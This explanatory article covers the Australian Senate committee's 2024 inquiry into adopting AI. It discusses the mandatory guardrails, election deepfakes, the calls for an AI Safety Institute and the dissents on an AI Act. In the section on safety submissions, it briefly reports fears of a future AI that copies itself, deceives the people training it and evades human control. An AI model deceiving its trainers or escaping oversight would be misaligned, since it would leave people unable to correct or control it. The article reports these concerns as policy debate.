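# The Australian Senate inquiry into adopting artificial intelligence and its 2024 report

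## How the inquiry came about and how it was run

The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence was a temporary committee of the upper house of Australia's federal Parliament. Between March and November 2024, its six members took evidence on the benefits AI could bring the country and the harm it could cause. They made 13 recommendations, the first of which was a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI.

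The Senate creates a select committee to look into one subject, and the committee ends once it has reported. It can invite submissions, question officials and companies in public, and recommend laws, but it cannot pass laws or order the government to act, so its effect depends on the government's response. By custom, that response is due within three months, though a government faces little consequence for missing the deadline. The Australian Government (2026) responded to this committee's interim and final reports in a single document, about sixteen months after the final report.

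### Policy before the inquiry

Australia already had some AI policy when the inquiry began, nearly all of it voluntary. In 2019 the industry department had published eight voluntary AI Ethics Principles for businesses and agencies. In mid-2023 the government released a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, and asked the public where existing law fell short. It received 510 submissions, 447 of them public, according to *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, the second chapter of the committee's final report. More than a fifth came from individuals, and 345 people attended virtual town halls, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources noted in *Australian Government's interim response*.

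In that interim response, published on 17 January 2024, the government conceded that existing laws "do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur", a line critics would later quote back at it. It reasoned that an AI system can repeat a mistake across many people very quickly, that some of the harm may be irreversible, and that a court case afterwards comes too late to help. It also accepted that the law did not deal sufficiently with frontier models, meaning general-purpose models with capabilities that could severely threaten public safety. It said low-risk uses should carry on largely unimpeded. The law firm Mallesons pointed out in *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI* that the government had now committed to regulating rather than relying on voluntary promises alone, but had not decided whether to amend existing laws or do something else.

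To work that out, the industry minister appointed a temporary AI Expert Group in February 2024, with members from law, ethics and technology. The group was to advise until the end of June on what "high risk" should mean and which duties should be compulsory. ADM+S, in *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI*, credited it with leading the development of what came next. (ADM+S is a research centre on automated decision-making, and three of its professors sat on the group.)

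### The proposals paper of September 2024

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources then published a consultation paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), in early September, when the Senate inquiry was almost over. The paper gave the senators something definite to accept or reject. The department asked which AI counts as high-risk, what duties should apply to it, and what kind of law should impose them.

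The department proposed two routes into the high-risk category. One depends on how an organisation uses a system. The organisation would weigh the risk of harm to:

- a person's human rights
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position or reputation
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law

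It would then consider how severe and widespread the harm might be. A tool that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would count, but one that fills in payroll forms from existing timesheets probably would not.

The other route covers general-purpose models, such as large language models, regardless of their intended use. Nobody can foresee all their uses, and it may be too late to prevent a danger by the time it becomes foreseeable. The department proposed applying the duties to every such model. It also asked whether a technical cut-off, such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ computing operations, would work better.

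The duties themselves were the ten "mandatory guardrails". They would bind developers, who build, train or adapt AI, and deployers, who supply it or use it to provide a product or service. Ordinary end users would have no new obligations. Developers and deployers would have to:

1. Publish an accountability process that sets out policies, staff roles and training, and a plan for complying with the law.
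2. Run a risk management process that considers effects on people and society before the system is in use, and keeps looking for new risks afterwards.
3. Secure the system and govern its data. They would have to obtain training data legally, disclose its sources and check it for bias.
4. Test a system before release and monitor it from then on. Developers of general-purpose models would also have to run adversarial tests, which are deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous capabilities.
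5. Make sure that a qualified person can understand the system and step in. Where live supervision is impractical, a person must be able to review and reverse decisions later.
6. Tell people when AI makes or informs a decision about them and when they are dealing with an AI, and use best efforts to make AI-generated content detectable.
7. Give people whom the system has harmed a way to complain or contest the outcome.
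8. Share information along the supply chain. Developers would explain a model's data, limits and risks to deployers, and deployers would report serious failures back.
9. Keep technical records that outsiders can use to check compliance. Anyone training a large, state-of-the-art general-purpose model with potentially dangerous capabilities would also have to disclose the training run to the government.
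10. Pass a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market, then repeat it periodically and after any major change.

How strict these requirements would be depended on details the department had not settled. It said that developers, an outside assessor or a government body could carry out the conformity assessment, options that would involve very different levels of scrutiny. Most highly capable models come from overseas, as the department acknowledged, so the duty to disclose training runs would matter mainly if Australian law could reach foreign companies.

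The department then offered three ways of turning the guardrails into law.

Under Option 1, each agency would review its own legislation and add any missing guardrails. Businesses already know these laws, and a company working in a single sector would avoid a second layer of rules. But the department warned that regulators could move at different speeds or decide that AI was not a priority. It also said that duties that apply before a product reaches the market would be possible only where a law already allowed them, as the law on medicines and medical devices does.

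Option 2 was framework legislation. Parliament would pass one act containing the definitions and the guardrails, but these would have no force until Parliament amended other laws to refer to them. Existing regulators would then enforce them with their existing penalties. This would fix the inconsistent definitions but not the gaps, because many current laws place duties on businesses that use AI and may not apply to the companies that build it.

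Option 3, which the committee chose in November, was a new AI Act for the whole economy. It included duties enforceable in their own right and an independent AI regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers. The department modelled it on a bill then before the Canadian parliament. The bill made exceptions for sectors whose laws already contained equivalent protections, so even the most ambitious option would have left much existing regulation in place.

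Consultation ran from 5 September to 4 October. By 17 October the government had published 275 submissions, according to the lawyers Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis in *Taking responsibility* (2024).

### The committee, its members and its timetable

The Senate had set up the committee on 26 March 2024, more than five months before the proposals paper. The committee's *Introduction and background* (2024) reproduces the seven terms of reference:

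- recent trends and opportunities, especially in generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or code)
- risks and harms, including bias, discrimination and error
- approaches to reducing AI risks that were emerging in other countries
- uses that would benefit citizens, the environment or economic growth
- ways to foster a responsible AI industry in Australia
- threats from generative AI to democracy and to trust in institutions
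- the environmental impact of AI

The terms of reference do not mention catastrophic risk from advanced models, so groups that wanted to raise it had to do so under the items on risks and harms or on international approaches.

Tony Sheldon, a Labor senator from New South Wales, chaired the committee, and David Shoebridge of the Greens was deputy chair. Lisa Darmanin replaced Fatima Payman in the other Labor seat on 4 July 2024. James McGrath and Linda Reynolds represented the Coalition, the conservative alliance then in opposition, and David Pocock sat as an independent. (The membership page of the full report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), mistakenly lists Reynolds, a Liberal, as Labor.) Labor was in government but held only two of the six seats, so it could not count on a majority.

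The committee received 245 public submissions and held six days of hearings, on 20 and 21 May, 16 and 17 July, 16 August and 11 September. The second day was in Sydney and the rest were in Canberra. Some witnesses disclosed little. The senators sent Google a list of 28 of its products and asked which ones had supplied user data for training AI. Google replied that it trained only on publicly available data and referred the committee to its privacy policy. Meta did not answer whether it had used private messages from Messenger and WhatsApp. In practice, the committee's remedy was to describe these evasions in its public report.

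The original deadline was 19 September. Two days earlier, the Senate extended the inquiry to 26 November so that the committee could consider any effects of generative AI on the United States election of 5 November. The extension also gave the senators more time to study the government's proposed guardrails. On the original timetable, they would have had only about two weeks to do so and would have reported in the middle of the government's consultation.

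### AI in elections

The committee reported on elections first because Australia's federal election was due in 2025. It published this interim report in October 2024 (the final report misprints the year as 2023).

Much of the evidence came from Tom Rogers, then the Electoral Commissioner, whose account of the law appears in the committee's *Impacts of AI on democracy*. Australian law requires political advertising to carry an authorisation identifying who is responsible. A separate offence covers material likely to mislead people about casting their vote, and the courts have read it narrowly. Neither provision deals with whether a political claim is true. A deepfake, meaning a realistic AI-made video, image or recording of something that never happened, could therefore legally show a party leader announcing an invented policy, provided someone had authorised it.

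Rogers had plenty of foreign examples. In January 2024 a robocall that reportedly used a cloned voice of President Biden told voters in New Hampshire to skip the primary. In Indonesia a deepfake of the late president Suharto endorsed his old party. South Korea had gone furthest in response, banning deepfakes in campaigning for the 90 days before its April 2024 election. Its authorities reportedly found 388 violations. Edward Santow of the University of Technology Sydney told the senators that the Korean approach combined a new law, money for the regulator to enforce it, and close enough contact with social media companies to get material taken down quickly. A ban without that money and contact would presumably do much less.

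The Australian Electoral Commission (AEC) was an obvious candidate to enforce an Australian version, but Rogers did not want the job. He wanted better tools against false content about how and where to vote, but saw "a real risk of ruining the AEC's neutrality" if his staff had to judge whether political claims were true. The committee agreed with him. It thought attempts at AI disinformation in the coming election were almost certain, but that there was too little time to design a ban that protected satire and respected the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution.

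The five recommendations in the *Interim report* (2024) follow from that judgement. The committee asked the government to:

- introduce voluntary codes before the next election for watermarking AI content (embedding a signal that identifies it) and credentialling it (attaching a record of its origin)
- review stronger measures against political deepfakes, including mandatory codes and bans during election periods, in time to legislate before the election of the 49th Parliament
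- design any such laws to fit with the guardrails, the government's misinformation bill and its planned rules on truth in political advertising
- apply the guardrails to AI systems used in electoral or political settings
- improve AI literacy, including among parliamentarians

The second of these was slower than it may sound. The 2025 election would choose the 48th Parliament, so Information Age, in *Misinformation in federal election a near certainty*, took the date to mean the 2028 election. The committee made voluntary codes central because they could be ready in time, even though it had written that it was unconvinced they would be effective in the end.

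Four of the six senators clashed over the result, and the report lacked majority endorsement, AAP reported in *AI deepfake ads set to screen during federal election*. Two of them wanted stronger measures. Shoebridge (2024), in *Additional comments from the Australian Greens*, proposed a temporary ban on unauthorised AI-generated videos of candidates, from the issue of the election writs until the day after the vote, with exemptions for parody, satire, fair criticism and news reporting. Pocock, in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, went further and called for a ban on all generative AI content in election material. He argued that Australia had held 47 federal elections without generative AI and could hold one more while Parliament worked out proper rules. His ban would also have covered harmless uses, which Shoebridge's narrower version mostly avoided.

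In their October *Dissenting report*, Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds rejected any link to the misinformation bill or to truth-in-advertising laws, because they believed no government body should decide what is false in politics. They did not oppose voluntary codes in principle, but deferred their final position until after the American election.

After that election, the committee concluded that AI appeared to have had no significant impact on the election's course or outcome, and that reports of deepfakes were relatively few. The disinformation it considered notable, such as fake videos of ballot fraud and hoax bomb threats to polling places, had not involved AI. The finding has thin support, since the committee reached it within three weeks of the vote and cited no study. The committee still re-endorsed all five of its interim recommendations, reasoning that disinformation would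 continue and that the use of AI in elections needed watching.

In their November *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds accepted the same finding but drew the opposite conclusion, that AI disinformation was unlikely to be an imminent risk to Australian democracy. They now opposed the voluntary codes outright, though they supported the review of deepfake rules and the use of the guardrails in electoral settings. Their main practical objection concerned definitions in the Electoral Communications Bill, a government bill then before Parliament that would require a special statement on electoral material "substantially or entirely created or modified using digital technology". The bill included AI in "digital technology" but defined neither term. The senators argued that even under the committee's definition of AI, predictive text and routine photo adjustments might count. Campaigns would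 then put the statement on everything to be safe, and voters would learn nothing from it.

The point about over-labelling is good, although the words "substantially or entirely" should exclude the most trivial edits. The argument is also about compulsory labels, and is weaker against a voluntary code, which has no penalty for leaving the label off.

Pocock wanted a much stricter version of the same bill, with amendments banning AI in electoral matter altogether before the next federal election. In a second set of *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (2024), written as the last sitting week of the year began, he asked the government to bring the bill forward in that form and complained that it had acted on neither the voluntary codes nor the deepfake review.

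## What AI safety groups asked for and what the report took up

Most of the groups that wrote to the committee about the dangers of advanced AI asked for an AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test advanced models and advise on their risks. By August 2024 the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore had moved to create one.

### What Australia had already signed

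A year earlier, some of the same campaigners had asked for something more basic. Good Ancestors Policy, which took part in the government's 2023 consultation on AI, is a charity that aims to reduce existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and improve the long-term future, according to its submission to a state inquiry, *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023). Its *Safe and responsible AI* records that it urged the federal government to acknowledge that AI might cause catastrophic or existential harm, and to set up an Australian lab to assess and build safe AI. Its chief executive, Greg Sadler, complained in a 2023 release carried by Medianet that even the United Nations had recognised such risks "but the Australian Government won't".

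In November 2023 Australia was one of 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain. The signatories accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", because nobody fully understands what the models can do. They also encouraged developers to be open about their plans to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. Good Ancestors told the senators that by signing, Australia had committed itself to develop safety policies and ways of evaluating models, support an international research network, and cooperate more closely with other countries on frontier risk. The declaration has no legal force, and a country could do all of these things without founding an AI safety institute.

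The Seoul Declaration of May 2024 came closer to what the campaigners wanted, though they overstated it. Australians for AI Safety's press release *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* gives the date as 24 May and describes a commitment to "create or expand" safety institutes. National leaders adopted the declaration on 21 May, and its wording is looser. They supported participants' efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes or other relevant institutions, including supervisory bodies, so a government could satisfy the wording with a research programme. Australia had endorsed the idea of safety institutes, but it's a stretch to say it had promised to build one.

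### How the submissions argued from risk to remedy

Good Ancestors made the most detailed case for an institute. According to its *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*, the group's submission dealt with the dangers of misuse, where people deliberately use a system to do harm, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct or correct it. The institute would evaluate advanced systems, drive research on the safety of frontier models, and work with its counterparts overseas, but none of these functions involves licensing a model or blocking its release.

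The charity also asked the government to require safety screening of synthetic DNA by changing the rules in BICON, Australia's system of biosecurity import conditions. Laboratories can order DNA made to a sequence they specify, and screening checks those orders for dangerous sequences. This safeguard does not depend on controlling AI, because someone who had used an AI model to help design a pathogen would still need the physical material. It could therefore work even if the model was foreign and nobody in Australia had tested it. Import conditions would not cover DNA made in Australia, however, so domestic suppliers would need a separate rule.

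The campaign Australians for AI Safety sent a joint letter from more than 40 Australian AI experts. They also asked for an institute, mainly arguing that other countries were working out how to make systems "that approach or surpass human-level capabilities" safe, while Australia was in no position to learn from that work or contribute to it. They wrote that lessons usually come after something has gone wrong, and that this would be too late with systems this capable. Sadler was the campaign's spokesperson as well as the head of Good Ancestors, so the agreement between these two submissions carries less weight than agreement between unconnected groups would.

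In *Dear Senators, AI is an existential risk*, the software engineer Hunter Jay (2024) warned that if current trends continued, AI "could kill literally everybody on earth" before the senators campaigned for re-election in 2031. Jay, who had co-founded a company that makes fruit-picking robots, saw no existential risk in the systems of 2024 and expected the next generation to be much the same. He worried that what followed might be an AI more capable than a person at nearly every task, able to copy itself and to improve without human help. Developers train models by reinforcing the behaviour they want. Jay feared that this would stop working once a model could deceive the people training it, and that such a system would then control the future.

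He based his timeline on forecasts from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, which ranged from two to five years for roughly human-level AI. These executives were well placed to know, but their companies also gain when people expect rapid progress.

Jay's proposed institute was more ambitious than the one Good Ancestors described. It would develop methods for aligning powerful models (making them act as people intend), assess models and methods developed elsewhere, and work internationally to stop the release of any model that failed, anywhere in the world. An Australian agency could do the first two alone, but stopping releases abroad would need the agreement of the countries where the developers are based. He wanted an attitude similar to that taken in regulating nuclear weapons or research on dangerous pathogens, and asked the senators not to confuse these risks with "comparatively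 smaller problems like deep fakes, spam, or pornography".

Jay and Sadler both thought the existing National AI Centre was the wrong place for this work, because its job was to encourage businesses to adopt AI. The centre was also supposed to improve safe and responsible practice, and in 2024 it was drafting a Voluntary AI Safety Standard. But the standard was for organisations that use AI, and writing it was very different work from testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities.

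In the 2023 consultation, the Gradient Institute, which researches responsible AI, criticised the government's risk-based approach for failing to fit controls to the particular risks of each application and for ignoring the new risks to public safety from certain highly capable models. The government largely conceded the second point in its interim response of January 2024. The institute's chief executive gave evidence to the senators for 45 minutes that May, as reported in Gradient Institute's *Bill Simpson-Young presents to Senate committee* (2024).

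Support for a new body to oversee AI went beyond the safety campaigners. The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence listed Ready Research, the Existential Risk Observatory and Peter Slattery among the supporters of such a body, whose functions would include evaluating models. In the same footnote, it listed the IT company Infosys and the research centre ADM+S.

### What the public thought

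Several of these arguments relied on public opinion, mainly as measured by a University of Queensland survey that Good Ancestors described as representative of Australian adults. Australians for AI Safety reported that 80% of Australians regarded AI risk as a global priority. When asked what the government should focus on, "most respondents" chose preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes. The committee quoted a different result from the survey, that compulsory audits of AI before release were the second most selected priority.

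That second result suggests people were choosing from a list, in which case "most respondents" may mean only that catastrophe was the most common choice, not that a majority picked it. Naming a priority in a survey also requires no sacrifice, so the answers are good evidence that Australians were worried, but weaker evidence that they would accept slower adoption or higher costs to reduce the risk. A separate poll by the Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, found that more than half of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits.

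Sadler argued that, because of this distrust, the government would not get the growth it hoped for from AI unless it could show people that it was working to make AI safe. His charity, Good Ancestors, made the same argument to the Treasury in January 2025, after the inquiry had ended. Its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) cites estimates that AI adoption could be worth between $45 billion and $600 billion a year to Australia by 2030. That range is so wide that it is hard to estimate what an institute would have been worth.

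### The hearing of 16 August 2024

Sadler appeared before the committee with Soroush Pour, chief executive of Harmony Intelligence, a start-up that tests frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks, bioterrorism and loss of control. Sadler asked for an institute "on the UK model" to think specifically about frontier risks from the next generation of models.

Pour warned that the next generation of models could pose grave risks to public safety, and that the results could be catastrophic if the government did not work to prevent them. He also said an institute would help create "a powerful new export industry". The campaign's release cited a forecast that the global market for checking that AI is safe could reach US$276 billion by the end of the decade. Pour's own company was in that business and stood to gain. But his knowledge of the field came from the same work, and his financial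 interest doesn't make him wrong about the risks.

Microsoft also supported an institute, for milder reasons. Lee Hickin, who led its AI policy work in Asia, told the senators that countries were forming a network of institutes and that Australia had an opportunity to join. He mentioned investment in "learning, development and skills" and the value to Australian business of being represented abroad. Such an institute would place little burden on Microsoft. It's hard to tell from his remarks whether the company would have welcomed one with the power to demand access to its models.

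Pocock showed the most interest. When witnesses described what Canada and Britain spent on their institutes, he replied, "That seems very doable to me". He was also concerned that the industry minister, Ed Husic, kept creating temporary expert groups without moving towards a permanent institute. The government had funded a permanent AI advisory body in that year's budget, but its job was to advise on regulation and Australia's AI capability.

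The senators asked the two witnesses to answer further questions in writing. Parliament of Australia's *Submissions and additional information* lists five joint answers from Good Ancestors and Harmony Intelligence, which arrived on 29 and 30 August. Pocock asked about an institute's funding and structure, and about regulating deepfakes. Shoebridge asked how the Canadian and European AI acts would work in Australia, and how to engage the government on safety issues that cut across portfolios. Sheldon, the chair, asked about workplace participation.

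### What reached the final report

The final report ran to 222 pages, according to Cyber Daily's *Select committee on adopting AI makes 13 key recommendations* (2024). The committee gave frontier models and catastrophic risk a section of four paragraphs. One takes its definition of a frontier model from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and gives four examples of dangerous capabilities: designing chemical weapons, exploiting flaws in safety-critical software, producing persuasive disinformation at scale, and evading human control. The other three are about the Bletchley Declaration and rely heavily on the Good Ancestors submission.

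The committee offered no remedy in that section. It took up the request for an institute more than a hundred paragraphs later, in a discussion of auditing, where it grouped the request with rather different proposals. Infosys wanted a new profession of algorithmic auditors who could assure users that a system was safe and legal. The Kingston AI Group, made up of Australian AI professors, wanted a central audit body that would hold companies to their own statements about their products. The professors thought this was more realistic than regulating the industry directly, because most of it is overseas, and they compared the approach to food safety.

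An audit of that kind would catch a company making false claims, but it might miss a dangerous ability the company had made no claims about. Finding such abilities was the main reason for having a safety institute. The committee mentioned the institute as one example of "a body tasked with oversight of AI", which obscures this difference. The passage also doesn't mention that supporters had proposed the institute to address the catastrophic risks described earlier in the chapter.

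The committee addressed these risks in a single paragraph of its own views, along with social scoring and facial recognition databases. It accepted that frontier models might pose severe threats to public safety and global security, giving the design of chemical weapons as its example, and said that preventing the "use of AI for problematic and catastrophic purposes" was a key consideration for regulation. This covers misuse, but the paragraph leaves out loss of control, which was the other half of the Good Ancestors argument and nearly all of Jay's, even though the committee's own examples included "evading human control".

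The government's proposals paper of September 2024 had a similar emphasis, giving weaponisation as its example of catastrophic harm. Even so, Good Ancestors' *Mandatory Guardrails* calls the proposals paper "a substantial increase in maturity" compared with the government's earlier work.

None of the 13 recommendations called for an AI Safety Institute. The third came closest. It would class general-purpose models as high-risk, though mostly because of their developers' secrecy, market power and use of data. Those models would then have to meet the proposed guardrails, including testing requirements, and an institute could have provided some of the expertise needed to check the test results. The committee did not explain in its chapter on regulation why it left the institute out.

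Only Pocock took the idea further. In his additional comments, he wrote that the committee had heard "strong evidence" for a national AI safety centre, quoted Sadler's testimony, and recommended that the government fund one in the next federal budget. He did not say how much money or what powers the centre should have. He also wanted it to help keep Australia "at the forefront of AI research and development", whereas Sadler had asked for a body devoted to frontier safety. A centre with both jobs could face the same conflict that Sadler and Jay saw in the National AI Centre.

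Neither major party took a position on the recommendation, according to *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election*, a 2025 campaign release published by Kalkine Media. The Labor government eventually established an institute, which Ayres and Charlton described in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* as a way to evaluate new AI capabilities and support timely action on the risks.

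## The final report and where the senators disagreed

The committee made 13 recommendations. Two of its six senators, both from the Coalition, wrote a dissenting report. Shoebridge, for the Greens, and Pocock each wrote additional comments, which members use when they accept a report but want to add to it.

The table summarises the recommendations in the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024). In their *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds replied to each recommendation and opposed only the fifth outright.

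| No. | The committee's recommendation | The Coalition senators' reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI across the economy (Option 3) | Only as a last resort |
| 2 | A definition of high-risk AI based on principles, with a non-exhaustive list of examples | Robust principles would make the list redundant |
| 3 | General-purpose models on that list | Same objection |
| 4 | More support for Australia's own AI capability | Agreed that the capability is important |
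| 5 | A definition of high-risk AI that covers uses affecting people's rights at work | Opposed |
| 6 | Work health and safety law extended to risks from AI | Supported, for "legitimate" risks |
| 7 | Consultation with workers and employers on further rules | Supported |
| 8 | Continued consultation with creative workers about technology companies' use of their work | Opposed breaches of copyright, but took no clear position on the recommendation |
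| 9 | A requirement that developers disclose, license and pay for copyrighted training material | Called on developers to be open, without saying whether the law should force them |
| 10 | Urgent consultation on paying creators for AI output based on their work | Supported |
| 11 | A right to ask how significant automated decisions are made, with other privacy reforms | Held back a position |
| 12 | A legal framework for automated decisions in government services, and a body to monitor them | Noted that consultation was under way |
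| 13 | A coordinated approach to the growth of AI infrastructure | Supported |

### The argument over an AI Act

The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence rejected Option 1, adapting existing laws one by one, because it expected each area of law to end up with its own rules, which would worsen existing gaps and inconsistencies. It thought the threats from high-risk AI were broad enough to need a single approach across the economy.

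The committee saw merit in Option 2, framework legislation that takes effect through amendments to other acts. Some of those acts would need changing anyway, and it gave workplace and electoral law as examples. But the committee worried that Parliament would reform some areas first and let rights in other areas "fall through the cracks". AI also changes quickly, so Parliament might have to keep updating many separate acts. A standalone AI Act would avoid these problems and still allow targeted amendments elsewhere.

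The committee conceded that an AI Act could duplicate existing rules, but decided that better coordination, more efficient regulation and consistency with other countries outweighed this drawback. It asked the government to minimise the duplication but didn't estimate its cost or say how to reduce it, although the Canadian bill behind Option 3 already included one method, exempting sectors with equivalent protections.

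This reasoning is a stronger argument against Option 1 than against Option 2. Framework legislation would put the definitions and guardrails in one place, so Parliament would only need to update them once. The more serious problem with Option 2 is that, as the department had pointed out, many existing laws may not apply to the companies that build AI. The committee didn't state this explicitly when it compared the options.

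The examples from other countries are also weaker than they look. The committee named the EU, Canada, the UK and the US, but by its own account only the EU had a comprehensive AI law in force. Canada's bill had not passed, the UK had announced a bill after years of leaving AI to existing regulators, and President Biden's executive order relied mainly on guidelines.

McGrath and Reynolds did "not necessarily oppose" an AI Act. They wanted the government to amend existing laws first and use a new act only for gaps that amendments couldn't fill. They based this on three submissions quoted in the committee's chapter. The Financial Services Council warned against red tape where an industry already had rules to reduce the risks. The Governance Institute of Australia cited the Corporations Act, the Privacy Act and the Australian Consumer Law. DIGI, which represents digital companies, wanted the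 government to clarify and strengthen existing law before passing AI-specific laws.

These submissions show that many laws already apply to AI, but not that they work well enough. The Governance Institute itself asked the government to review how effective these laws were. The department had also found that many of them are written as if a human is acting or deciding, and that people may struggle to get redress if they can't see how a system works.

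The committee was a little unfair to the case for adapting existing laws. It wrote that support came "particularly from the big tech companies", yet its chapter also quotes the public broadcaster SBS and the Human Rights Commissioner, Lorraine Finlay. Finlay wanted to adapt existing laws where appropriate, then regulate any gaps that AI had created. Her view is close to the Coalition's position and she had no product to sell, but McGrath and Reynolds didn't cite her.

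They also claimed, without giving evidence, that an AI Act would "invariably infringe on private sector productivity". Such a law could instead raise productivity if it made people trust AI more, which is similar to the argument Sadler had made for an institute. The government had attributed Australia's low use of AI partly to a lack of public trust.

The two senators still attacked the government for "complete inaction". This was literally untrue, since the recommendations they were replying to were based on the government's own proposals paper. But the complaint was fair with regard to binding law, because the government had not introduced a bill to impose the guardrails ten months after admitting that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm. However, the Coalition's preferred approach of amending laws one at a time could easily have taken longer than passing a single act.

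### Defining high-risk AI

The committee recommended defining high-risk uses of AI through principles together with a non-exhaustive list of examples. It reasoned that a list could leave out something dangerous, particularly as new uses keep appearing, and that principles alone could leave businesses unsure whether the law applied to them. The Law Council and the Tech Council of Australia had both supported this combination in the government's consultation.

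McGrath and Reynolds replied that good principles would already cover everything on the list. But a business can also use a list to check whether it is covered without needing a lawyer. The two senators also complained that the report gave the recommendation little attention, and the argument for it is only one paragraph long.

Payroll errors can seriously harm workers, so in Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers*, the committee found it "concerning" that the department did not expect payroll software to count as high-risk. If the department and the committee disagreed about ordinary office software, employers would probably disagree about it too.

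### General-purpose models and the companies' evidence

Recommendation 3 would name general-purpose models as high-risk. The committee's reasons mostly concern the companies that make them: their secrecy, market power and aversion to regulation, and their use of copyrighted work and personal information without consent. The committee also complained about the companies' "disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions".

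Amazon confirmed it had used a "limited number" of voice recordings from Alexa, its home assistant, to improve the service. It answered most follow-up questions by pointing to its terms of use and privacy policy. Google said that by default it did not train on customer data from Cloud and Workspace. When senators asked about Gmail, Google's witness replied only that the company's models were trained on publicly available information from the web.

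Meta confirmed that it had trained AI on public Facebook and Instagram content published since 2007. It said it left out the accounts of people under 18. It would not say whether it used photos of children posted by their parents, or photos that adult users had posted before turning 18. Senators asked whether someone posting in 2007 could have knowingly agreed to train a technology that did not yet exist. Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's director of global privacy policy, replied, "I can't speak to what people did or did not know."

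All three companies relied on their privacy policies. The committee cited a study that found Australians would need an average of 46 hours a month to read every privacy policy they encounter.

Lucinda Longcroft, Google's regional director of government affairs, conceded that the company trained on copyrighted work without permission or payment. She argued that models would otherwise have gaps in their knowledge of modern events and social issues. Amazon refused to answer questions about copyright, and Meta said it had too much data to know definitively what was under copyright. Another Google witness, Tulsee Doshi, defended the company's secrecy partly by citing the need to protect intellectual property. The committee called it hypocritical for Google to protect its own intellectual property while taking other people's.

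The senators also had evidence from outside the hearings. In May 2024 a Stanford University index scored models on 100 indicators of transparency. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 49, Google's Gemini 47 and Amazon's Titan 41.

All this is a strong argument for making companies disclose more, but a weaker one for treating every general-purpose model as high-risk, because a company can be secretive about a fairly harmless product. The department had a better reason for the high-risk label, which was that nobody can foresee everything such a model might do. The committee mentioned the breadth of possible uses only as one item in a list of complaints.

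It dismissed concerns about cost on the grounds that any firm able to build these models could afford to comply. That is plausible for Google, but the guardrails would also bind companies that adapt someone else's model. About 85% of Australian AI companies have 50 or fewer employees, according to Parliament of Australia's *Developing the AI industry in Australia*. The recommendation also puts models on a list of *uses*, which leaves it unclear whether a shop that drafts emails with a chatbot would be using high-risk AI.

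McGrath and Reynolds were just as critical of the companies' answers and called the risk to Australians' cybersecurity "unprecedented", but they proposed no specific rule to force the companies to answer.

### A CV-screening tool under the three options

Suppose a software company adapts an American large language model to rank job applications and sells the tool to an Australian retailer, and the tool marks women down. According to evidence in Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, an Amazon recruitment tool that learned from CVs sent mostly by men discriminated against women applying for technical jobs. The Australian proposals paper and the EU's AI Act both treat CV screening as high-risk. The three options differ in who would have to prevent such discrimination.

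Under Option 1, a rejected applicant could still complain under discrimination law if she found out that a tool had ranked her. Parliament would add guardrails separately to the laws on discrimination, privacy and work, so the retailer might face different definitions in each. The companies behind the tool would be harder to hold liable. The research centre ADM+S told the committee that consumer guarantees would probably apply to businesses that build applications on top of a model, but not to the model's developer.

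Option 2 would give everyone the same definitions and guardrails, but Parliament would have to apply them through a particular law, such as discrimination law. If that law covered only employers, the retailer would have new duties but the two companies that built the tool might not.

Under Option 3, the software company would have to test the tool and pass a conformity assessment before selling it. The retailer would have to tell applicants about the tool and give them a way to contest the result. Recommendation 3 would also put duties on the American developer, such as explaining the model's limits to the software company, but Australia might struggle to enforce them abroad. The retailer could also have to answer to both an AI regulator and the discrimination authorities over the same ranking, the kind of duplication the committee had conceded.

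The Coalition would start with Option 1 and pass an act only to fill the gaps it left. In this case the gaps might be large, because existing laws are least likely to cover the companies best placed to find the bias before it hurts anyone. Even a government that treated an AI Act as a last resort might therefore need one.

### AI at work

The committee wanted the definition of high-risk AI to include any use that affects people's rights at work. It argued that employers have more bargaining power than their staff and know more about how AI influences decisions such as rostering.

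Recommendation 5 is about AI that affects workers' rights, whoever operates it, so it would not normally cover an employee who summarises a document with a chatbot. McGrath and Reynolds objected to treating every use of AI "by 'people at work'" as high-risk, which the committee had not recommended. But the payroll example suggests the committee's definition could cover a lot of routine software, so the worry about red tape has some basis.

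The two senators supported their objection with a Microsoft executive's forecast that AI could create 200,000 jobs and add up to $115 billion a year to the economy. This is an estimate of what AI might contribute, and does not measure how much recommendation 5 would reduce that contribution. The Productivity Commission, which cited an estimate of the same size, had warned that robust forecasts were difficult to make.

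The two sides agreed less on recommendation 6 than the table suggests. Australian safety law requires employers to identify and minimise risks and to consult workers, who may stop work if the danger is serious and immediate. The committee wanted the same approach for AI, including for the effects of surveillance. Unions and some Australian companies that sell AI supported this. McGrath and Reynolds accepted it for "legitimate" risks, but rejected a union body's description of keystroke and email monitoring as dehumanising. The committee had used the same word about AI surveillance and management. A government that adopted recommendation 6 with everyone's support could still have to decide whether stress from constant monitoring is a safety risk.

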